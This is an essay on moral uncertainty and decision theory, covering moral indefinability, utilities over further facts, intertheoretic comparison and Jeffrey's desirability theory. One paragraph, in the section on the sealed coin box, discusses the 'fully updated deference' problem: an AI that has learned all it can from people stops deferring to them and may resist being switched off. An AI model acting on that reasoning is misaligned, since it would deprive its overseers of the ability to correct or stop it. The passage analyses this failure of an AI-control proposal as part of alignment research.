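Richard Ngo argues for what he calls "moral indefinability", the idea that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary choices as we would like. One of his arguments is that our moral intuitions evolved under many pressures, some of them conflicting, because they helped our ancestors coordinate. We therefore shouldn't expect principles drawn from them to give consistent answers about situations our ancestors never faced. For example, most people think that killing children is terrible and that not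 having children is fine. But many also think that human extinction would be terrible whether it came about through deaths or a lack of births, and it is difficult to find one principle that fits all these views.

Ngo also argues from the vagueness of ordinary concepts. We know roughly what a table is, but there is no sharp line between tables and desks, or large flat rocks on stilts. If "contentment" and "suffering" are similarly vague, a moral principle that uses them will have no definite answer in some cases. He rejects the suggestion that ideal reflection would make everything precise, because there is no single correct way to idealise a person, as the planner and her 24 orders illustrate.

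These arguments are strongest if morality depends on our attitudes. A realist can accept Ngo's whole account of where our intuitions come from and still conclude that our intuitions are a poor guide to the moral facts, which may be definite. Ngo grants that his view is harder for realists to accept. He compares the view to the claim that no neat theory specifies exactly which foods he enjoys, which few people would find surprising.

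When a question has no answer, as in Papineau's unclear cases, assigning a probability doesn't seem right. Stephen Schiffer describes Sally, who regards Tom as a borderline case of baldness. She is ambivalent about calling him bald but doesn't think there is a fact she is missing. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder have tried to explain much of moral uncertainty in this way, as hesitation about applying a vague concept. Ridge replies that people agonise over whether they must tell a friend's spouse that the friend has been unfaithful, but nobody agonises over whether to call a man bald. This is good evidence that people *think* there is an answer, but it doesn't show that there is one. Someone who became convinced that there wasn't might agonise less, or just as much because she still had to choose.

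Ridge's own test shows the difference between being ignorant of a fact and being sure that there is no fact. Suppose the planner could buy a ticket that pays $1 if clearing the marsh is definitely wrong, and another that pays $1 if it is definitely not wrong. If she is ignorant of a fact, she might pay 60 cents for the first and 40 cents for the second. If she is sure that there is no fact, she should pay nothing for either, because neither will ever pay out. Her prices then add up to 0 instead of 1, so they can't be her probabilities for a claim and its negation.

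She can still assign a probability to there being no answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the creature's pain definitely counts, a 20% chance that it definitely doesn't, and a 50% chance that there is no fact about whether it counts. Clearing the marsh is worth −6 if the pain counts and 4 if it doesn't, so the first two possibilities contribute 0.3 × (−6) + 0.2 × 4 = −1. The third has no definite value, but if we let its value be anything from −6 to 4, it contributes between −3 and 2. The total is then between −4 and 1. Leaving the marsh alone is worth 0, which is within that range, so she can't use the calculation to decide whether to clear it.

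With other probabilities it might. If she were 70% sure that the pain definitely counts, 20% sure that it definitely doesn't, and 10% sure that there is no answer, the total would lie between −4 and −3. She should then leave the marsh alone, whatever rule she adopts for cases without an answer.

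## Acting on a utility that depends on further facts

The planner has to decide what to do about the marsh even if she never finds out what the creature feels. Let her utility be U(w, m), where w is the physical state and m is a further fact, such as whether the creature is conscious or which moral theory is true. She can assign a probability to each possible m and average her utility over them. Under one condition, she then makes the same choices as someone whose utility depends only on w.

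### Averaging over the further facts

Take an act a, such as clearing the marsh. The planner may not know which physical state would result from it, and she may not know m either, so its expected utility is a sum over every combination of w and m:

EU(a) = Σ P(w, m | a) U(w, m)

The sum simplifies in five steps:

1. The probability of w and m together is the probability of w multiplied by the probability of m given w. So P(w, m | a) = P(w | a) × P(m | w, a).
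2. Suppose that for someone who already knew w, learning which act the planner chose would not make m any more or less likely. Then P(m | w, a) = P(m | w). Statisticians say in such a case that w "screens off" m from the act.
3. Putting these together and summing over m first, EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) [Σ P(m | w) U(w, m)].
4. The sum in square brackets does not depend on the act. It is the averaged utility of w, so call it V(w).
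5. So EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) V(w).

The last line is the ordinary expected-utility formula for an agent whose utility function is V. She may never have thought about m, but she and the planner give every act the same expected utility, so they rank all acts in the same order.

They continue to agree as they gather evidence, provided that w also screens off m from the evidence. After an observation e, the expected utility of an act is Σ P(w | a, e) V(w). The observation changes how likely each physical state is, but it does not change V.

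This condition is easier to meet than it looks. The planner's act and whatever her instruments record are physical events, so a complete description of the universe already includes both. Someone who knows w learns nothing new from being told that the planner cleared the marsh, so being told can't change their probability for m.

Someone who thinks experience isn't physical could find an exception. When she burns her hand, she learns that a certain kind of brain activity comes with pain, and on her view no physical description contains that fact. Learning it might make her more confident that the creature feels pain, even though it doesn't rule out any physical state.

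Leaving that case aside, a defender of reductive utility can say that agents with further facts in their utility functions behave just like agents without them. But the planner gets V's numbers from her opinions about m, so V would change if she changed her mind about m. Whether V is fixed therefore depends on what could change her mind.

### The coin in the sealed box

LessWrong's entry *Moral uncertainty*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, describes an AI agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. Inside a sealed box, a device flips a fair quantum coin, and then explosives destroy it. The agent's true utility function is U₁ if the coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it will act as if its utility function were 0.5 × U₁ + 0.5 × U₂.

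Strictly speaking, how the coin landed is a physical fact, so w includes it. But the derivation works in the same way if we replace w with a description of everything except the coin. That description screens off the coin from anything the agent can do or see. Suppose the agent is choosing what to build on a plot of land:

| | U₁ (heads) | U₂ (tails) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garden | 10 | 0 | 5 |
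| Library | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A small version of each | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

It will build a small version of each, although it is certain that this isn't the best option. An agent that didn't know about the coin and valued the three options at 5, 3 and 5.5 would do the same.

The LessWrong entry concludes from this example that, in general, moral uncertainty must be resolvable by "some conceivable observation" to function as uncertainty. The agent still doesn't know how the coin landed, but its ignorance doesn't function as uncertainty because it makes no difference to what the agent does.

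"Resolvable" is too strong a condition. If a technician standing near the box thought she had heard how the coin landed, and people like her were right 80% of the time, the agent would have a good reason to ask her, even though her answer would leave some doubt. In the entry's own example, an agent values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent will study the history of the assassination to find out what cake is worth, though it can never be completely sure.

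"Conceivable", on the other hand, is too weak a condition. We can conceive of a witness who somehow survived inside the box, but an agent that is certain there is no such witness will still act on the average.

The word "observation" causes the most trouble, because who shot Kennedy is part of the physical state w. The cake agent therefore already has a fixed utility function over complete physical states, which gives cake 8 in some and 10 in others. Reading a history book tells it more about which state it is in but doesn't change the function. Its uncertainty about value shows up in its behaviour only if we describe outcomes briefly, as in "I eat cake". If we describe them completely, no observation of the physical world can distinguish an agent who is uncertain about the further fact m from one who has the fixed utility function V. Only a change in P(m | w), the probability of m given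 a physical state, could distinguish them.

### What an answer about the creature is worth

Suppose clearing the marsh is worth 10 if the creature isn't conscious and −40 if it is, and leaving the marsh alone is worth 0 either way. The planner puts the probability that the creature is conscious at 0.3. Clearing has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5, so she leaves the marsh alone.

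Now suppose she could find out whether the creature is conscious before deciding. There is a 70% chance she would learn that it isn't, in which case she would clear the marsh and get 10, and a 30% chance she would learn that it is, in which case she would leave the marsh alone and get 0. The expected utility of finding out first is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Without the answer, her best option has an expected utility of 0, so she should be willing to give up anything worth less than 7 to get it.

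She already has the creature's complete physical record, so she can't get the answer by studying the marsh further. She might get it by thinking or from a philosopher's argument. If an argument convinced her that the creature isn't conscious, P(m | w) would fall from 0.3 to 0 for the same physical state w, and the averaged utility of clearing would rise from −5 to 10.

Like the planner, an agent whose utility function is fixed at V assigns −5 to clearing the marsh and 0 to leaving it, so it leaves the marsh alone. But if both were offered the decisive argument in exchange for 3 units of utility, the planner would accept, since 7 − 3 is more than 0. The other agent would refuse, because clearing would still be worth −5 to it whatever the argument showed.

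An argument need not be decisive to be worth hearing. The planner will clear the marsh if her probability that the creature is conscious drops below 0.2, so an argument can help her if it might lower her probability that far. Suppose a panel of philosophers gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whichever verdict is right. If she clears the marsh only when the panel says that the creature isn't conscious, her expected utility is 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (−40) = 3.2. A panel that was right only 60% of the time wouldn't help her, because she would leave the marsh alone whatever it said.

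One complication is that the planner's thoughts presumably leave traces in her brain, so a complete w would include her reasoning and her conclusion. A fixed utility function could then match her choices by assigning 10 to clearing the marsh after a sound argument that the creature feels nothing, −40 to clearing it after a sound argument that it suffers, and −5 to clearing it after no argument.

Such a function would need an argument-detector as well as Demski's beauty-detector. Otherwise the agent could get its 10 by hypnotising itself into the convenient conclusion. The function would also have to include a response to every argument the planner might meet. The planner can't work all this out beforehand, though perhaps an ideal reasoner could. When an argument surprises her, she changes her probabilities for physical states she had already considered, and she could not have written down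 a utility function in advance that would have predicted the change.

If no argument could ever change her P(m | w) from 0.3, she is in the same position as the agent with the coin. This might happen if experience is a further fact with no physical effects, and reasoning can't reveal the laws that connect it to the physical facts. Someone who had no opinion about the creature but disliked cleared marshes, and assigned them a utility of −5, would make all the same choices about the marsh.

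The same reasoning causes difficulties for one proposal for keeping AI systems under human control, which is to make an AI uncertain about its utility function and have it learn the function from people. The AI would then let people switch it off because they know something about its goals that it doesn't. Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference" is that the AI would usually do better by observing people until it had learned all it could from them. It could then average over any remaining uncertainty to get a fixed utility function, and would have no further reason to defer to anyone. If it could foresee this, it might even resist being switched off now. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that such uncertainty matters only while there is still something to learn, but doesn't find the problem a very compelling objection. The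 problem is dangerous because the AI may have started with the wrong range of possibilities. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI could learn which colour to use by watching people, but it couldn't learn that they didn't want the paperclips.

### Confidence or importance?

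The planner leaves the marsh alone because there is a 30% chance of something very bad. Someone else might leave it alone because she thinks there is a smaller chance of something worse. Could we tell them apart by what they do?

Start with the planner's utilities and double all of them on the hypothesis that the creature is conscious. Then lower the probability of that hypothesis from 3/10 to 3/17:

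| | Planner | Second planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the creature is conscious | 3/10 | 3/17 |
| Utility of clearing if it is | −40 | −80 |
| Utility of clearing if it isn't | 10 | 10 |
| Expected utility of clearing | −5 | about −5.9 |
| Expected utility of finding out first | 7 | about 8.2 |

For any act, the second planner's expected utility is the first planner's divided by 0.85. Expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility, so halving the probability of one hypothesis and doubling the utilities under it changes no act's expected utility. The probabilities are then 0.15 and 0.7, which add up to only 0.85, so both must be divided by 0.85 to add up to 1. This gives 3/17 and 14/17. It also divides every expected utility by 0.85, so the ranking of acts stays the same.

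Offering to sell the two women an argument doesn't tell them apart either. If the creature is conscious, the second planner's utilities double for everything she cares about, including whatever she gives up in payment. A loss of 3 then counts as 6 for her, so its expected size is also 3 divided by 0.85. New evidence doesn't help, since it multiplies both women's odds by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

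Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a thing depends on which state of the world is actual. For example, a homeowner may value money more if her house floods, since she will need it for repairs. If she pays a high price for flood insurance, she may think a flood is likely, or she may think it is unlikely but that she would badly need the money.

Ridge's test for moral confidence has the same weakness. An agent was indifferent between $500 for certain and a gamble that paid $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it isn't, which made her probability that lying is wrong 4/9. But suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to her if lying is wrong, because she would want to make amends to people she has lied to. If p is her probability that lying is wrong, her indifference now means that 2 × 1000p + 100(1 − p) = 2 × 500p + 500(1 − p), so p is 2/7 rather than 4/9.

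Decision theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that a prize has the same value in every state. That assumption is reasonable for bets on dice, because the way a die lands rarely changes how much someone wants money, but it is much less reasonable when m is a hypothesis about what things are worth.

One response is that probability and utility only describe choices, so the two planners do not differ. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, prefers the view that they measure real states of mind. He points out that if utilities only described choices, rationality would require little more of a morally uncertain person than consistent preferences, and "have transitive preferences" is useless advice for someone who wants to know what to do. The planner can also tell us that she is 30% confident, but if we believe her, we are relying on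 what she says about her own mind and not on what she chooses.

### Comparing value across moral theories

If m is a moral theory, the planner needs to know how values on one theory compare with values on another. Philosophers in this debate usually call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its "choiceworthiness". They represent a theory by a function that gives each option a number. On the standard assumptions, the theory determines this function except for its zero point and unit, so multiplying every number by 100 gives a function that represents the theory equally well.

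Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give her money to the right recipient. She has a 0.4 credence in an impartial theory and a 0.6 credence in a theory that favours her family:

| | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give to a malaria charity | 1000 | 40 | 424 |
| Give to family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

Giving to the charity scores much higher. But if we multiply the numbers for the family theory by 100, giving to the charity scores 2,800 and giving to her family scores 3,604. She can't work out from either theory which table to use. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jennifer Rose Carr compares averaging such numbers to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

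Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, think that nobody can solve this problem. Others look for something the theories agree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* considers someone who is sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty does too. She can assume that a unit of welfare is worth the same whether or not beauty matters, which puts both theories on one scale. The planner could use this method if she were unsure whether the marsh's beauty mattered. It is much less help to someone deciding between utilitarianism and Kantianism, which may not agree about the value of anything.

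Another approach is to give every theory equal weight before adjusting for its probability. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size on every theory. But each theory's scale then depends on which options are available, so an agent will weigh the same two theories differently as her options change. Over a series of choices, she can end up with an outcome that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest instead equalising the variance of each theory's numbers over all possible options.

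MacAskill and colleagues suggest that there is a single scale of choiceworthiness, and that every moral theory is a theory about where options fall on it. MacAskill had earlier compared choiceworthiness to electric charge. We can measure charge in coulombs or faradays, but one object has more charge than another whichever unit we use. Similarly, the numbers we assign to choiceworthiness are arbitrary, but the strength of a reason may not be.

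If they are right, the lottery winner's question has an answer, though she may not know what it is. But the scale also allows two versions of utilitarianism that rank all acts and gambles the same way, even though everything matters twice as much on one as on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether these would be rival theories, and how anyone could get evidence for one over the other. The difference would matter to someone who was also considering a Kantian theory, because the doubled version would count for more against it, but that doesn't tell her which version is true. She is like someone trying to tell the two planners apart, except that the doubt is her own and introspection may not settle it.

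Carr's alternative is to stop dividing probability between theories. Instead, the agent should have probabilities for how choiceworthy each option really is. If u stands for the true measure of moral choiceworthiness, whatever that is, then the value of an option a is

EU(a) = Σ P(u(a) = λ) × λ

where λ runs over the amounts of choiceworthiness that a might have. The planner could be 30% confident that clearing the marsh is worth −40 compared with leaving it alone, and 70% confident that it is worth 10. She gets −5 again, and she never had to ask how one theory's units convert into another's. This fits the way people ordinarily think about such questions. Someone can wonder whether breaking a promise would be slightly wrong or very wrong without having any theory in mind.

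Ron Aboodi replies in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* (2022) that the comparison still needs to be justified, because the problem was never specific to theories. The planner still needs a reason to think that the badness of clearing the marsh, if it is bad, is four times the benefit if it isn't. Aboodi does think that people can use Carr's method. His objection seems right, but it leaves Carr's proposal no worse off than the others, and hers at least places the difficulty in a judgement that people already make.

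Makins has another way to avoid comparing theories. He would ask the lottery winner how strongly *she* would want to give to the charity if the impartial theory were true, and how strongly she would want to if the family theory were true. Both answers measure the strength of her desires, so they are on the same scale. The philosopher Richard Bradley thinks it is confused to compare desires across suppositions in this way. Makins answers that we readily compare beliefs across suppositions, for instance when we ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

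Makins's proposal also limits the influence of extreme theories. If a theory implies that some act is a trillion times worse than murder, even a very small credence in it could otherwise decide everything the lottery winner does. On his view it needn't, because she might not care a trillion times as much even if the theory were true. But the weight of a theory then depends partly on how much the agent cares about morality. Someone who would hardly care about the creature's pain, even if she were sure it mattered, can clear the marsh without being irrational. Makins accepts this because he is concerned only with whether people pursue their own ends sensibly. He adds that others can still criticise her on moral grounds.

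Some moral views don't include numbers. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid both theft and murder but don't specify how much worse one is than the other. MacAskill and colleagues think an agent should use different methods for such views, some of them taken from voting theory. Carr doubts that a credible theory could consist of a bare ranking. A bare ranking of giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school would put them in the right order but leave out that the last is *much* worse than the others. Carr suggests representing a theory like this with a range of numbers. Chile's latitude is similarly a range, from about 17 to 56 degrees south, rather than a single number we don't know. The drawback of using ranges is that they sometimes forbid very little.

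Côté (2023) is more pessimistic than any of these writers. In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, he argues that on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined, and that every rule for deciding under moral uncertainty has pathological results.

### Should moral uncertainty guide action?

Catholic theologians had a version of this debate in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive, and some allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Suppose the planner now knows that the creature is conscious, but puts the probability that the pain of such creatures matters morally at 0.3. Let the utilities be the same as before, with "matters" in place of "is conscious".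 These Jesuits would let her clear the marsh, because the permissive principle has a probability of 0.7. The Jansenists would forbid it, and so would someone maximizing expected utility. If her probability fell to 0.1, clearing would have an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5, and only the Jansenists would still object.

A modern rule with a similar result to the Jesuits' is to follow the theory one finds most probable. Its advantage is that it doesn't require comparing values across theories. But under this rule, the planner should clear the marsh even if the benefit were tiny and she were 49% confident that clearing it was an atrocity. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule, abandoned it in 2022, partly because it can lead an agent to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory she gives any credence to.

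Choosing the option most likely to be right is no better, as Frank Jackson's case about ordinary uncertainty shows. A doctor named Jill has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will nearly cure him. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a partial cure is worth 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100, then drug A has an expected utility of 90, and drugs B and C each have 0. Jill should prescribe drug A, although she is certain it isn't the best drug for him.

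Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman think that moral uncertainty should not guide action in this way. On their view, what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about everything else, but not on their beliefs about which moral principles are true. So the planner should take her 0.3 into account if it is the probability that the creature is conscious, but ignore it if it is the probability that the creature's pain matters. In the second case, she should leave the marsh alone if the pain does matter and clear it if it doesn't, however confident she is either way. The formula for U(w, m), by contrast, treats every further fact alike.

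The distinction is harder to draw if moral facts are natural facts, as the Cornell realists think, because it is not obvious why uncertainty about them should count for less than uncertainty about nerve cells. Weatherson and Harman could answer that the difference lies in how we judge people, whatever kind of facts moral facts turn out to be.

Weatherson argues that someone who weighs up moral theories is motivated by a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks this is a kind of fetishism, because a good person cares about her friends and about suffering, not about rightness as such. This is persuasive about a man who visits a friend in hospital only because a calculation favoured it, but less persuasive about the planner. She may hold back because she is worried about the creature and isn't sure whether her worry is appropriate, without ever having thought about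 rightness in the abstract.

Harman's argument is about blame. If what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, someone who was sure that an atrocity was permissible would have an excuse for committing it, and Harman thinks he has none. One can agree with her and still think there is some reason to act on one's beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues separate this question from blame by calling an option "appropriate" if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer it. On that definition, a fanatic's act could be appropriate given his beliefs even if he was fully to blame for holding them.

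Defenders of moral hedging also point out that people don't know the true moral principles and have to decide anyway. Weatherson and Harman can accept this, because people sometimes can't know the ordinary facts either, and one sense of "ought" still depends on those facts. But telling Jill to prescribe drug A seemed right because she needed advice she could use. The planner needs such advice just as much, and she can't use "leave the marsh alone if the creature's pain matters" when she doesn't know whether it matters.

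According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* shows that ignoring an agent's moral beliefs can even require her to do something she is certain is morally worse than an alternative. This can happen when her moral beliefs and her other beliefs are connected. Suppose an informant she trusts completely has told her that either animals matter and a certain pond is empty, or animals don't matter and the pond is full of frogs. She thinks the second is 90% likely. She can drain the pond, or she can fence it off at a cost of 1. Draining does no wrong in either case and avoids that cost, so she is certain that it is better.

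Suppose that animals do matter, so draining a pond full of frogs would be worth −20. If we combine this moral truth with her 90% confidence that the frogs are there, draining has an expected value of −18 and fencing has a value of −1. Weatherson and Harman's view then seems to imply that she ought to build the fence, even though she knows it would be a waste.

They could reply that she should use the probability of frogs *given that animals matter*, which is 0. That gives the right answer about the fence, but it requires her to act as though the pond had no frogs when she thinks it is almost certainly full of them. She would have to say yes if a child with a dangerous allergy to frogs asked to play there.

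## Preferences over propositions instead of worlds

The planner's averaged utility V(w) takes a complete physical state, but nobody has ever had one in mind. When people work out what they want, they think about descriptions that leave out nearly everything about the world, such as "the marsh is still there in spring". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a version of expected utility theory on such descriptions. Demski prefers it to reductive utility, partly because descriptions can be about beauty or pain as easily as particles.

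### Desirability

In Savage's theory, which economists use more often than Jeffrey's, an agent has beliefs about states of the world, such as whether it will rain, and desires for outcomes. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Jeffrey replaces all three with propositions, which are things that can be true or false, such as "It will rain" and "I clear the marsh". Acts differ from other propositions only in that the agent can choose to make them true. Every proposition that she thinks possible has both a probability and a desirability, which measures how good she thinks it would be for the proposition to be true.

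The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the central formula. Divide a proposition p into incompatible ways of being true, p₁ to pₙ, that cover every case. Then

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

For two incompatible propositions A and B, this becomes

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The desirability of "A or B" is therefore the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by how likely each is.

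Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that the swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown. Suppose she puts the chance of cramp at 10%, and the chance of drowning if she gets it at 2%. Swimming without cramp is worth 10 to her, getting cramp and surviving is worth 0, and drowning is worth −1,000. The desirability of "I swim and get cramp" is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −20, so the desirability of "I swim" is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

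If she then hears that the water is very cold and raises her estimate of the chance of cramp to 50%, the desirability of swimming falls to −5, although she cares about the same things as before. Broome thinks this happens with everything people want, because nobody is ever certain what good or harm it will bring. Jeffrey needs only one quantity, whereas Savage has to separate the utility of an outcome, which does not depend on the agent's beliefs, from the expected utility of an act, which does.

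The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for numbers of this sort to represent them. One condition, Averaging, requires that "A or B" never rank above both A and B or below both. Another, Impartiality, concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions, A and B, are also equally probable. The test combines each with a third proposition, C, that is better than both. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, because otherwise one combination would give a better chance of C. Impartiality requires the result to be the same for every such C. Jeffrey wrote that this condition is there "because we need it" and admitted that it has little appeal of its own.

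Bolker's conditions do not determine the agent's probabilities completely. Suppose a football fan cares only about whether her team wins its next match, which can't end in a draw. She thinks a win and a loss are equally likely, and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. We can multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 plus half its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number. The win then has a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 2/3, while the loss has a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −2. Her preference ordering stays the same, and the new numbers still satisfy Jeffrey's formula. So her preferences fit both the opinion that the match is even and the opinion that her team will probably win.

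According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey got this right, since we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on someone's preferences to settle everything she believes. We can still ask the fan what she thinks, as with the two planners who disagreed about how likely the creature was to be conscious.

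### Propositions that always leave something out

A complete description of a world is a proposition that is as specific as possible. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require such propositions to exist. Bolker's theorem assumes that none do, because its set of propositions must be "atomless", meaning that the agent can divide each one into more specific ones. For example, she can divide "it rains tomorrow" by whether a coin would land heads, then divide each part again by a second toss.

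Demski describes the resulting standpoint as a view from somewhere, in contrast to Nagel's view from nowhere. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* says that reductive utility starts from the universe and what it contains, whereas Jeffrey starts from the agent and what she can think about. She infers both quarks and tables from her experience, so her beliefs are no more fundamentally about one than the other. She can still be a physicalist. She might believe that tables consist of quarks and still have opinions about tables that she never derived from opinions about quarks.

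The planner can therefore consider the proposition "the marsh is beautiful" alongside propositions about particles. She needs a probability for it, and she has to update this probability sensibly as she learns more about the reeds and the light, but she does not need a procedure for determining from a list of particles whether the marsh is beautiful. Let D be the most detailed physical description of the marsh she has considered. If she is 60% sure that a marsh fitting D is beautiful, and thinks that D would have a desirability of 8 if it is and 3 if it isn't, then the desirability of D is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

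If worlds are physical states, as in reductive utility, "the marsh is beautiful" has to pick out a set of those states. Once D is a complete physical description, it determines whether the marsh's state is in that set, so the probability of beauty given D must be 1 or 0. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require this, and the planner's probability can stay at 60% however much physical detail she adds to D.

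*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, defends the theory as both rich and austere. An agent can include any proposition she can entertain, such as one about her own choices or beliefs, and she can leave out whatever she thinks is impossible. Savage's theory, by contrast, requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, so an agent has to rank an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't.

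If propositions are sets of possible worlds, a moral principle that is false in every world must have a probability of zero. A richer set of propositions may help. If propositions are simply things the agent can think, then "pleasure is the only good" and "pleasure is not the only good" can both have a positive probability, as long as neither is a logical contradiction. However, Jeffrey's theory still gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent who hasn't finished a long proof also needs something like logical induction. Broome and the Stanford Encyclopedia explain propositions as sets of possible worlds, which brings back the problem with principles that are false in every world.

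### The button

Demski's main example against computable utility is the procrastination paradox. An agent gets 10 if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. On each day it loses nothing by waiting until the next, but if it reasons this way every day, it never presses the button and gets −10.

The history of the world can be written as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for each day on which the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. Suppose a machine could calculate the agent's utility from this string to within 1 unit. If the string were all zeros, the machine would have to print a number between −11 and −9 and halt after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. If another string had zeros in those thousand places and a 1 in the next, the machine would read the same thousand zeros and print the same number, although the correct answer is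 10. So no machine can calculate this utility function. Even if the history includes the agent's source code, a machine can't always work out from a program's code what the program will eventually do.

An agent that follows Jeffrey never has to evaluate the whole string. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will press the button on the first day, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on. These add up to 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. As the days go by without a press, its opinions change as follows:

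| Days without a press | Probability that it will ever press | Desirability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Each line is easy to calculate, and the lines fit together as Jeffrey's formula requires. At the start, the agent assigns probability 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, which would be worth 10, and probability 3/4 to moving to the second line, which is worth −10/3. The average is 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−10/3) = 0, which matches the first line. "I press the button now" has a desirability of 10 throughout, so in practice the agent would press it at once.

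Demski's argument from this example goes roughly like this:

1. To choose well, an agent has to compare propositions such as "I press now" and "I wait".
2. It can do this if its desirabilities are coherent and it can calculate how they should change as it learns more.
3. In the button case it can meet both conditions, although no machine can calculate its utility from a complete history.
4. So a rational agent does not need a computable utility function on complete histories.

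Demski doesn't claim to have solved the procrastination paradox. In his preferred version of the view, logical induction supplies the standard of coherence, and the agent may revise its expectations in any way that a clever trader could not easily exploit. Such an agent presses the button in the simple case if it has any doubt that it will press later. But if waiting has some real benefit, it might wait forever while believing every day that it will stop. Demski thinks this belief would be coherent. We might still object strongly if a system we had built behaved this way, and he asks how we could give it feedback that would prevent the mistake.

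The argument also leaves open whether the agent has a utility function on complete histories that no machine can compute. Demski notes that someone who keeps the usual theory of probability, which starts from worlds, could also require only that expectations be computable. In a later comment on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he agreed that he had "set up a false dichotomy for illustration". He had wanted to show that we can assign both beliefs and utilities directly to events without first defining worlds. He also thought that uncomputable utility functions look strange if utility starts from worlds, but natural if utility is a coherent set of expectations about events. He credited most of this to Richard Jeffrey, who had the insight several decades earlier.

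Separating these points makes the argument less of a threat to the view that value depends only on physics. The string of zeros and ones is a physical record, and it determines whether the agent gets 10 or −10, so someone could accept everything Demski says about the button and still hold that view.

### Replies to Demski

One reader objected that Demski had chosen a bad set of worlds. If an agent cares only about whether it ever presses the button, its utility function needs just two inputs, "pressed" and "never pressed", and any machine can calculate that. A sample space, the set of possibilities over which an agent spreads its probability, can contain whatever possibilities the agent's model of the world distinguishes. They don't have to be physical configurations of the universe.

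Demski replied that two possibilities are too few, because the agent observes only whether it has pressed the button today, and its model has to represent that too. The reader answered that the days could go into the agent's beliefs and stay out of its utility function. This works, but the agent then has to calculate the probability of "pressed" from what it knows about the separate days, which may be as hard as calculating a utility from the whole string.

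Demski responded to the suggestion that worlds are models in an agent's head by saying that agents never finish imagining a world. They can always add another fact, even one with no effect on anything else. This seems right as a description of how people think, and it is a good reason not to insist on complete worlds. But always being able to imagine a further fact does not show that there is one.

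In a longer review, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy agrees with Demski that an agent whose utility is a function of physical configurations has to redefine its utility function every time its understanding of physics improves. It would be more natural for its preferences to concern things like human welfare. But she thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent frames its propositions and how it revises their desirability after an observation, and would include a proof that the result gives useful guidance.

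Kosoy is also unconvinced that we need uncomputable utility functions, and she doubts that Jeffrey's theory handles them as easily as the button example suggests. In her counterexample, coin flips choose a computer program at the beginning of time, and the button goes down on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. A machine can compute the chance of a press on any day n, because a program can use only a limited number of coin flips in n steps, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

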